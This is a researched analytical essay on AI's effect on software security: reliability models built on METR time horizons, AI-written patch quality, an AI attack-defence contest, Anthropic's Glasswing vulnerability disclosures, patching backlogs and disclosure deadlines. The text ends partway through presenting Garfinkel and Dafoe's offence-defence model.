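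The lack of independence between attempts hurts an attacker most when it needs to breach one particular target. A gang willing to ransom any hospital can move on if its model can't break into one, and its attempts on different hospitals are closer to independent. Clustered failures improve a defender's odds of fixing every flaw. In the extreme case, a tool that fixes either all 100 flaws or none, and works 99% of the time, has a 99% chance of fixing them all, compared with 37% if each fix succeeded or failed independently. When the tool fails, though, it leaves all 100 flaws unfixed.

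Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Let each attempt succeed with probability $p$, get the attacker caught and shut out with probability $d$, and otherwise change nothing. However long the attacker keeps trying, the chance of succeeding before getting caught is

$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $d$ at 20%, the attacker has a one in three chance of succeeding before being detected. If nobody is watching, $d$ is zero and the attacker eventually succeeds. This is usually the case when an attacker is looking for flaws in a program, because they can work on a private copy. Retries therefore help a lot with finding a flaw and writing an exploit, and much less with moving around inside a network that a security team is monitoring.

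The number of steps in an attack also affects how reliable the AI must be. An intruder who needs five steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, completes them all only about a third of the time. Retrying a failed step helps if the intruder can do so from the same position, but not if the failure has crashed the machine or alerted its owner.

### Reliability and task length

So far $p$ has been a fixed number, but an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays experts to do each task, takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts as the task's length, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In METR's latest figures,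 the longest 50% horizon of a public model is 27 hours, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

A defender who needs 99% can't do much with a 50% horizon. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one into the other. Assume that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means one that a human would have needed. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through $h$ hours of such work then has a 25% chance of getting through $2h$, and in general its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

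$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,t/h}.$$

This is called a constant-hazard model because survival analysts call the failure rate a hazard. Radioactive decay follows the same model, and $h$ is the agent's half-life. Ord's explanation was that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Solving for the length at which the success rate is $p$ gives

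$$t_p = h \times \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

For 99%, the fraction is 0.0145, or about 1/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes. Its 99% horizon would have to double 6.1 times to reach 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until about September 2028. In 2025, when the doubling time was seven months, Ord estimated that the same step would take roughly four years.

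The model also gives a rough estimate of how much earlier an attacker can start. An attacker who accepts a 10% success rate can use the 27-hour model on tasks of about 90 hours. Under this model, the 10% horizon is always 229 times the 99% horizon, and at the current pace the 99% horizon takes 28 months to reach the 10% horizon's present length. Anthropic's earliest Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos Preview about five months before an equivalent open-weight model came out. If a defensive task needed 99% reliability, with nobody checking the work, and the matching attack needed only 10%, a five-month head start would cover less than a fifth of the 28-month gap.

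### How well the constant-hazard model fits

METR publishes 80% horizons, so we can directly check the model's prediction for that success rate. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper. The figures for GPT-5 come from a post by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* that quotes METR's report.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon according to METR |
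|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The first prediction is within the margin of error, as Ord noted. The second is too high by three quarters. Both predictions overestimate how much AI can do reliably, which is what matters to defenders.

Ord himself gave up the constant hazard in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

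$$S(t) = 0.5^{\,(t/h)^k}.$$

When $k$ is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When $k$ is below 1, the success rate falls quickly over the first stretch of task length and more slowly after that. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Applied to a 27-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the two curves differ more and more as the required reliability rises:

| Success rate needed | Task length, constant hazard | Months until 27 hours | Task length, Weibull ($k$ = 0.6) | Months until 27 hours |
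|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 6 | 4.1 hours | 10 |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 10 | 1.2 hours | 16 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 22 | 1.4 minutes | 37 |

At 99.9% reliability, the Weibull curve gives a horizon of less than two seconds, which is a good reason not to extend it that far. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" because the log-logistic's is 20 times as long as the Weibull's and the data can't show which is right.

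METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. If a setup mistake makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent will score only 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have had nearly identical doubling times (212 and 213 days in its original study).

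The 23-minute figure is also more precise than the tasks allow. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with length, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement in reliability could therefore move a model's 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30 minutes.

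The 50% horizon is also not very precise. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours. The 95% interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had so few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This imprecision matters less for the 22-month wait, which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings and doesn't include $h$. But the wait depends heavily on the shape of the curve and on whether the recent pace continues.

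#### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

Zhao shows that Hamilton's curve can arise even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the agent's hazard, its rate of failure at each point in a task, is constant on each kind but higher on the hard ones. Among short tasks, most failures come from the hard half. As tasks get longer, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so nearly all its successes come from the easy half, where the hazard is low. The combined curve therefore flattens out as it would if the hazard fell during each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

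Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If a task's difficulty is fixed and the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds in both of two runs at a given rate should be half the length at which it succeeds in a single run at that rate. In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this ratio pointed clearly to a falling hazard. For five leading models in METR's earlier dataset, it pointed to a rising hazard. The test relies on several assumptions that nobody can check from the data, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Its results for METR's newer dataset also depend on how METR obtained the human completion times.

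A defender has to check all of an agent's work if the agent fails at random. But if it nearly always succeeds on one kind of flaw and nearly always fails on another, a security team can learn which is which, then use the agent with little supervision on the kind it handles well, even for tasks far longer than 23 minutes. The tasks in METR's data on which every run succeeded or every run failed suggest that this second pattern is fairly common.

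#### Messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR says that agents do worse on messier ones. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios suggest that a horizon from a test suite is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised in a real organisation. They don't show that METR is wrong about its own tasks, because the companies measured different work in different ways.

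The mismatch probably affects defenders more. Breaking into a machine is a fairly well-defined task, since the intruder either gets control of it or doesn't. Repairing a hospital's software involves undocumented equipment, colleagues who must agree to downtime, and unwritten requirements.

### Patches that pass their tests

A clear signal of success also decides how much good it does to retry. Programmers check a patch by running tests on it, so a defender could have an AI system write patches until one passes. Suppose that each attempt produces a correct patch with probability $p$, a wrong patch that passes the tests anyway with probability $w$, and otherwise one that fails. The patch that finally passes is correct with probability

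$$\frac{p}{p+w},$$

however many attempts it took. Retrying makes it nearly certain that the defender ends up with a passing patch, but does nothing for the chance that a passing patch is right. For an attacker, $w$ is close to zero, because an exploit that gives the attacker control of a machine has proved itself.

Some evidence suggests that $w$ is not small. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives AI systems real bug reports from open-source projects and runs the projects' tests on the resulting code. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, reports that human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed. It attributes the rejections to code quality and broken conventions, so many of those changes may have fixed the bug, and half is too high an estimate of the share of wrong patches. Still, a maintainer who would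 reject half of the passing changes has to read all of them, which takes away much of the time the AI saved. In its own follow-up work, METR similarly found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

A security patch may block the known exploit but leave the underlying flaw open to a slightly different one, or it may fix the flaw but break something users depend on. Ordinary tests may miss either failure. Contests in which AI agents attack and defend working machines give some direct evidence about the second.

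### Attack and defence in the same contest

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for security specialists. In each match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes to defend their own machine and break into the other team's. Each team had two AI agents, one attacking and one defending, both running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent had only the other machine's network address. Teams scored points for capturing files called flags, which prove that an intruder has got in, and for keeping services running.

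Defence succeeded more often than attack only when fixing one flaw was enough to count as success. Of the 46 teams, 25 fixed at least one flaw and 13 got into the opposing machine. The number of successful defences fell to 11 when defenders also had to keep their services fully available, and to 7 when they also had to keep every intruder out.

| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Rate | Difference from the attackers' rate |
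|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets in | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender fixes at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | Significant ($p$ = 0.02) |
| The same, with services fully available | 11 | 23.9% | Not significant ($p$ = 0.81) |
| The same, with no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% | Not significant ($p$ = 0.21) |

Of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw, 14 (56%) lost uptime during the match. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, such as those for remote login. But patches did not cause all of the lost uptime. The match-by-match results show that 7 of the 21 teams that fixed nothing (33%) also lost some. With so few teams, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Uptime alone decided 8 of the 11 matches that had a winner, because neither side captured a flag.

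Balassone and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inevitable advantage. Their results are compatible with that conclusion but don't show that the two sides are equal. The 95% interval for the difference between the attackers' success rate and the defenders' success rate with full uptime runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The two tasks also aren't equivalent, since a defender could succeed by fixing one flaw while leaving others open.

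The format also took away the attackers' main advantage, because a real intruder can retry for weeks and these agents had 15 minutes. Thirteen teams got in, but only six captured a user's flag and one captured the flag that requires full control of the machine. The researchers think lack of time was part of the reason. The format put defenders at a disadvantage too, because they had to start work during the attack, whereas a real security team can test a patch before anyone attacks. Humans sometimes had to redirect the agents, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the software that ran the agents.

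The drop from 25 to 11 is probably the most useful result, because the same agents produced both numbers. A test that only checks whether an AI system fixed the flaw can make the system look more than twice as useful to a defender as a test that also checks whether the service kept running.

### Cheaper checks

Defenders can lower their own threshold by making failures less harmful. A defender with a working exploit for a flaw can run it against each candidate patch on a copy of the system, run the ordinary tests, and discard any patch that fails either. The AI system can then be wrong most of the time, as long as the checks catch its mistakes. A more varied set of exploits and tests lowers $w$, the chance that a bad patch gets through. Installing the patch on a few machines first, with a quick way to reverse it, lowers $F$.

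Defenders are in nearly the same position as attackers when they look for flaws. A false alarm takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't stop anything from working, and a reviewer can confirm that a flaw is real with a demonstration that crashes the program. An AI system that is right one time in ten can therefore help both sides find flaws, but it is unfit to repair them unsupervised.

Checks of this kind are easy for a company whose software runs on ordinary servers, which it can copy as often as it likes, but harder for a hospital scanner or the controls of a power station, where a faithful copy may cost as much as the original and some failures appear only in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies missing quality assurance as an obstacle, because critical sectors have difficulty adopting an AI tool for defence without an accepted way to establish that it is reliable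 enough. Attackers can use the same model against these sectors without anyone's approval.

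## Finding, fixing and installing: where software defenders lose time

Billions of devices use wolfSSL, an open-source library that encrypts their traffic. Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates and make a fake bank website look genuine. Anthropic could describe this publicly in May 2026 because wolfSSL's maintainers had already fixed the flaw. But the fix protects a device only after its manufacturer builds the new version into the product and the owner installs the update.

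Handling a software flaw takes six stages: discovering it, confirming it, reporting it, writing a patch, releasing the patch and installing it. AI has made discovery much faster, and flaws now pile up at the later stages.

### What still waits for people

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla later found and fixed 271 flaws for a single release, Firefox 150, while testing Mythos Preview. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, also finds them faster now, with several a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, writes Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy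 and Disclosure*.

Each finding starts as a hypothesis. A model can help confirm it by writing an exploit, as Mythos did for wolfSSL. Anthropic also has six outside security firms reproduce findings in open-source code, judge how serious they are and write the reports. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls this human review "the rate limiting step". By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 findings.

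Sending a report takes no time, but a maintainer has to read it. Maintainers had responded to 71% of Anthropic's reports by November.

AI can also draft the patch. Anthropic's *Claude Security*, a tool that companies use to scan their own code, drafts a fix for each confirmed flaw, but a person must approve the fix before it ships. Approval matters because AI-written patches can introduce new security problems, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports, citing work by the companies 1Password and Veracode.

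AI helps least with release and installation. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, but warns that many users may not have installed it.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, to test how well machines can find and patch software flaws without human help. Seven finalist teams each built a system. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the systems scored points for demonstrating a flaw and for supplying a patch that removed it. Together they found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for them.

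Some accounts of the final say that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, while others give 86% and 68%. Both count 54 flaws found and 43 patched, but the lower percentages are out of 70 challenges and the higher ones are out of 63. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found, which is a more useful measure of the patching stage.

These totals pool all seven systems, so a defender who used only one would have done worse. The contest also left out most of the delay defenders face, because a patch could score without a volunteer reviewing it or anyone installing it on a working machine.

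### A time budget

By convention, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released before then. Maintainers can patch much faster than that. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

Installation usually takes longer than writing the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days after a patch came out to fix half of the affected systems, and that about 8% were still unfixed after a year. The 2025 edition looked at flaws in "edge" devices, such as firewalls, which sit between a private network and the internet. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws during the year, in a median of 32 days. The two editions measured different sets of flaws, so the drop from 55 to 32 days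 doesn't show that organisations got faster.

| Stage | Quick patch | Patch at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to patch | 14 days | 90 days |
| Patch to installation on half of systems | 55 days | 55 days |
| Total | 69 days | 145 days |

This budget gives only a rough sense of scale, because it combines figures from different populations and leaves out the wait between discovery and report, for which Anthropic publishes no average. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview 143 days before an equivalent open-weight model came out. If a maintainer patched quickly, half of the affected systems would have the fix in time even if the report arrived as late as 20 June. Even a report on the first day would be slightly too late if the maintainer took until the deadline to patch.

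The two-week average probably understates how long a typical flaw takes to fix, because Anthropic could calculate it only from flaws that maintainers had already fixed. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Once the other 455 are fixed and counted, the average will rise.

Anthropic first said that few flaws had been patched because most reports were still well inside the 90-day window. As of May, 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported and 97 patched, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. All of those reports were more than 90 days old by late August. In early September the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even if all 421 were among the flaws reported by May, maintainers had patched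 only 26% of that group. Some of the rest were no doubt false alarms that needed no patch, but the window clearly wasn't the main reason for the delay.

### What Glasswing's partners found

Glasswing has produced two sets of numbers. One covers flaws that partner organisations found, mostly in software they are responsible for. The other covers flaws that Anthropic found by scanning open-source projects, and is the only set that outsiders can check.

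About 50 partners found the more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic announced in May, all of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its staff considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

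The Hacker News reports that by October the partners' total was at least 129,000 verified flaws, found between April and July. Anthropic said that more than 33,000 flaws had so far been rated high or critical, including some from its own open-source scans, so the number of serious flaws had risen about threefold since May. The full total is about thirteen times the May figure, but the May figure counted only serious flaws.

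These totals come from a survey that only some of the partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as high. That may be right, but the partners who answered could be the ones with the most to report.

The bigger gap is in the number of fixes. Mozilla's 271 flaws are a clear success because Mozilla had fixed them all by the time anyone counted them. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 129,000 have been fixed. It offers only indirect signs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest. Anthropic can reasonably withhold details of unpatched flaws, since they would help attackers,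 but it could publish the number of fixes without revealing where the flaws are.

### The open-source ledger

For open-source software, Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings before any human review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
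| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic's reports grew by about 21 a day and maintainers' patches by about three. The number of reports without a patch therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, clearing them would take nearly four years even if Anthropic sent nothing more. (Maintainers won't need to patch all of them, because some are false alarms and some are real bugs that they have no intention of fixing.)

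Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the project's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure" because the ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. Between early September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes to the ledger.

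Each of these numbers is correct, but dividing 217 by 37,966 is misleading. The larger number includes every crash or suspected flaw Claude produced, before any checking, and maintainers couldn't patch the ones that were never sent to them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article comparing the two accounts, also points out that the dashboard lists 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger marks 217 as fixed.

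| Measure of success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's | 217 of 37,966 findings | 0.6% |
| Ledger fixes per report | 217 of 5,087 reports | 4% |
| Dashboard fixes per report | 629 of 5,087 reports | 12% |

The last measure is the fairest of the three, though it depends on trusting the dashboard over the ledger. The dashboard counts any fix that a maintainer releases after getting a report, whether or not the maintainer replies. That may account for part of the gap, but Anthropic's definitions don't explain why 412 patched flaws have some other status in the ledger. The gap was 219 in early September and has since widened. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile the ledger and that too few people reviewed it.

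His own count suggests that 217 is too low. He has traced 442 CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, to Anthropic's work. But 442 isn't a count of fixes either, because one flaw can have two CVEs and a CVE can appear before a patch does. In May, Anthropic gave another reason for undercounting. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the fix.

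VulnCheck also notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which it takes as a sign that they are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the question, as Anthropic does.

### False, overrated and duplicate reports

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are true positives applies to the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed, or about 17% of the total. Anthropic sent the firms the most serious findings first, so the reviewed findings aren't a random sample. The true positives also include bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainer won't fix, so a firm can count a report as valid even though it gives the maintainer nothing useful to do.

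Maintainers also disagree with Claude about severity. Among the findings that had both ratings in the ledger in September, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical and maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that projects apply their own rules, which Claude doesn't know, and that the outside firms agree with Claude's exact rating 88% of the time. But the 88% covers only findings in the ledger. By May, the firms had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical and had confirmed that rating for 62%.

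The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have had a worse experience than the averages suggest. In May their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that can send findings directly to projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had by November rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as low-severity and left nine undecided, so six of the 25 decided reports (24%) described real flaws. Experts have examined curl for years, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left than most projects, and a larger share of reports about it will be wrong.

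Curl's maintainers have since changed their rules. Cornelißen writes that from 26 October they accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources. This saves them from having to handle each of these reports confidentially, but attackers can read them too.

Some reports describe a flaw that the maintainer already knows about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic lowered its totals because it discovered that it had reported many of these duplicates to maintainers. VulnCheck saw the number of duplicates rise from two in September to more than 1,650 in November, and concluded that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The increase isn't evidence that outsiders found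 the flaws first, but it does support VulnCheck's main complaint, because maintainers were receiving the same bug more than once.

There is separate evidence that others found some flaws before Anthropic did. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another AI security company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. When two friendly teams find the same flaw, defenders waste a little effort, but the overlap also means that an attacker with a similar model could find it.

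### Companies and volunteers

In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found by Anthropic's scans, which mostly used the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through a confidential reporting process.

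A company that scans its own code doesn't have to find the right contact, write a report for strangers or wait for a reply. It can tell its paid staff to put fixes first. It also knows how the software is used, which makes it easier to decide whether a flaw matters. Firefox's code is open source, but Mozilla employs people to work on it and fixed 271 flaws for one release. Paid staff and control over releases therefore seem to matter more than whether the code is public.

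Maintainers told Anthropic in May that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes further help the company has offered since then, including a fund with $35 million in Claude credits. The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but a volunteer still has to read each patch.

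Better reports may help as well. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that has reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects. He checks each flaw and attaches a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports alone can't explain why maintainers have patched only 12% of Anthropic's. The comparison is imperfect because Cornelißen is describing his own work and may have picked responsive projects, and because some projects got far more than 7.5 reports from Anthropic. But 3,225 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports went out without independent review, often at the maintainers' request, and unreviewed reports take maintainers the most time to check.

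### Patches and rumours as clues

Attackers can find the flaw that a patch fixes by comparing the old and new versions of the program and working out what was wrong with the lines that changed. This used to take a specialist days or weeks. Silvanovich writes that language models have made it so quick that defenders should plan as if exploitation begins as soon as a patch is released, though she calls this an imperfect model of what attackers do.

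The head start then matters less. Suppose that owners take $I$ days to install a patch and that attackers take $x$ days to turn it into an exploit. If nobody attacked the flaw before the patch came out, the exposure period is

$$E = \max(0,\; I - x).$$

With the 55-day delay in the budget, half of the systems are exposed for at least 25 days if attackers need 30 days, and for at least 55 days if attackers need no time. The length of the head start isn't in the formula because, once the patch is out, only faster installation or some other protection shortens the exposure.

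Attackers probably don't need the best model for this either, because explaining a change is easier than searching a whole program for a flaw. Sometimes they don't even need the patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer who gave AI agents only a rough idea of an unpublished flaw, which they found before the public patch was available. A commenter on the post identifies him as a maintainer of the OCaml compiler who works with Claude and DeepSeek V4 Pro and has no access through Glasswing.

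Open-source projects are especially vulnerable to this. Their maintainers often discuss and write fixes in public, and the finished release may not reach users until some time later. The developer's proposals include preparing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and "virtual patching", in which a network operator blocks the traffic that would trigger a flaw while the software stays unpatched. Virtual patching is useful to a hospital that can't update a scanner for months, as long as the scanner's traffic passes through something the hospital can update.

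### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Time-to-exploit is the interval between a flaw's patch or disclosure and the first known attack on it. In the best-known series, Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, put the average at 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020–21, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023. The commenter on Schneier's post quotes a more recent figure of minus seven days, from one of Mandiant's annual *M-Trends* reports.

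A negative average can combine attacks long before the patch with attacks well after it. Suppose that in one year attackers exploit five zero-days 30 days before the patch and five n-days 16 days after it. The average is minus seven days, although no attack happened near that day. If attackers also exploit five more n-days 16 days after the patch, the average rises to just above zero. The statistic would look better, but defenders would be worse off, with 15 flaws under attack instead of ten.

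Google's figures for 2026 suggest that something like this could be happening. Attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Google's researchers attribute the growth to fast attacks on serious flaws after disclosure, and they don't see a large increase in new zero-days. They think attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws. An AI agent discovered one of the flaws, which was in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven.

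All of these averages share a selection effect, because only a flaw that attackers have used can have a time-to-exploit, and most flaws are never used. The number of new disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to more than 10,000 in August, so the 141 were a tiny fraction of the total. A defender can therefore use an average of five days to judge how fast attackers move when they do exploit a flaw, but can learn very little from it about how likely they are to attack a given flaw. The average also misses attacks that nobody noticed. The most recent years tend to look faster than they will eventually prove to be, because a flaw from last year that attackers first use next year isn't in the data yet.

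Verizon's 55-day installation figure has a related problem because it covers only flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Owners have more reason to fix those quickly, so they probably take longer over the rest. Subtracting an average time-to-exploit from an average installation delay gives a rough idea of exposure for the flaws that attackers choose, but not for all 10,000 disclosures a month.

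### Shorter deadlines

The organisations that find the most flaws are now giving maintainers less time to fix them. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports sent from 1 January 2027. Anthropic reasons that models can help write fixes, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch instead of 45.

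Project Zero is also shortening its deadline, in two steps, and has dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for installation. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it publishes the details a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of when the flaw is patched. The last column below gives the day on which full details of a serious flaw would be published under each policy if a maintainer patched it on day 14.

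| Policy | Deadline for a serious flaw | Full details public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to the end of 2026 | 90 days | Day 59 |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days | Day 44 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |

In the time budget, half of the systems have the patch by day 69. Project Zero's current policy is the only one of the five that delays publishing details that long. Whether publishing details sooner does harm depends on how much attackers still rely on them. If attackers can read the patch itself within days, they gain little from a write-up on day 30, while defenders learn what to look for on their networks. Less skilled attackers may still need the write-up, and the old delay gave some protection against them.

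A shorter deadline also doesn't add maintainers. Anthropic admits that the shorter deadline will put more pressure on them, and it promises to attach a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a pace before sending a large batch of reports. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in specifications that many programs share.

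Anthropic has not kept strictly to its existing deadline either. In November it still had not publicly disclosed serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

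## Whether attackers gain first and defenders gain later

Many people who expect AI to make software safer in the long run expect it to make software more dangerous first. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the transition may favour attackers but that defenders will benefit more in the end, according to daily.dev's summary. An earlier Anthropic draft, which leaked, was more pessimistic. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes its warning that coming models would exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, is more optimistic. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the browser's flaws finite and says that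 defenders can "finally find them all".

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Bruce Schneier argues that defenders have the advantage for now, because finding a flaw to fix it is easier for an AI than finding one and writing a working exploit. He expects this advantage to shrink as stronger models become public. After Mozilla's announcement, he agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly.

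### Why more searching can help each side in turn

The best-known theoretical argument for "attackers first, defenders later" comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. They asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software, a program has $N$ flaws and the two sides search for them separately. A flaw gives the attacker a zero-day only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. If the attacker finds $A$ flaws and the defender finds $D$, the attacker can expect

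$$A \times \frac{N-D}{N}$$

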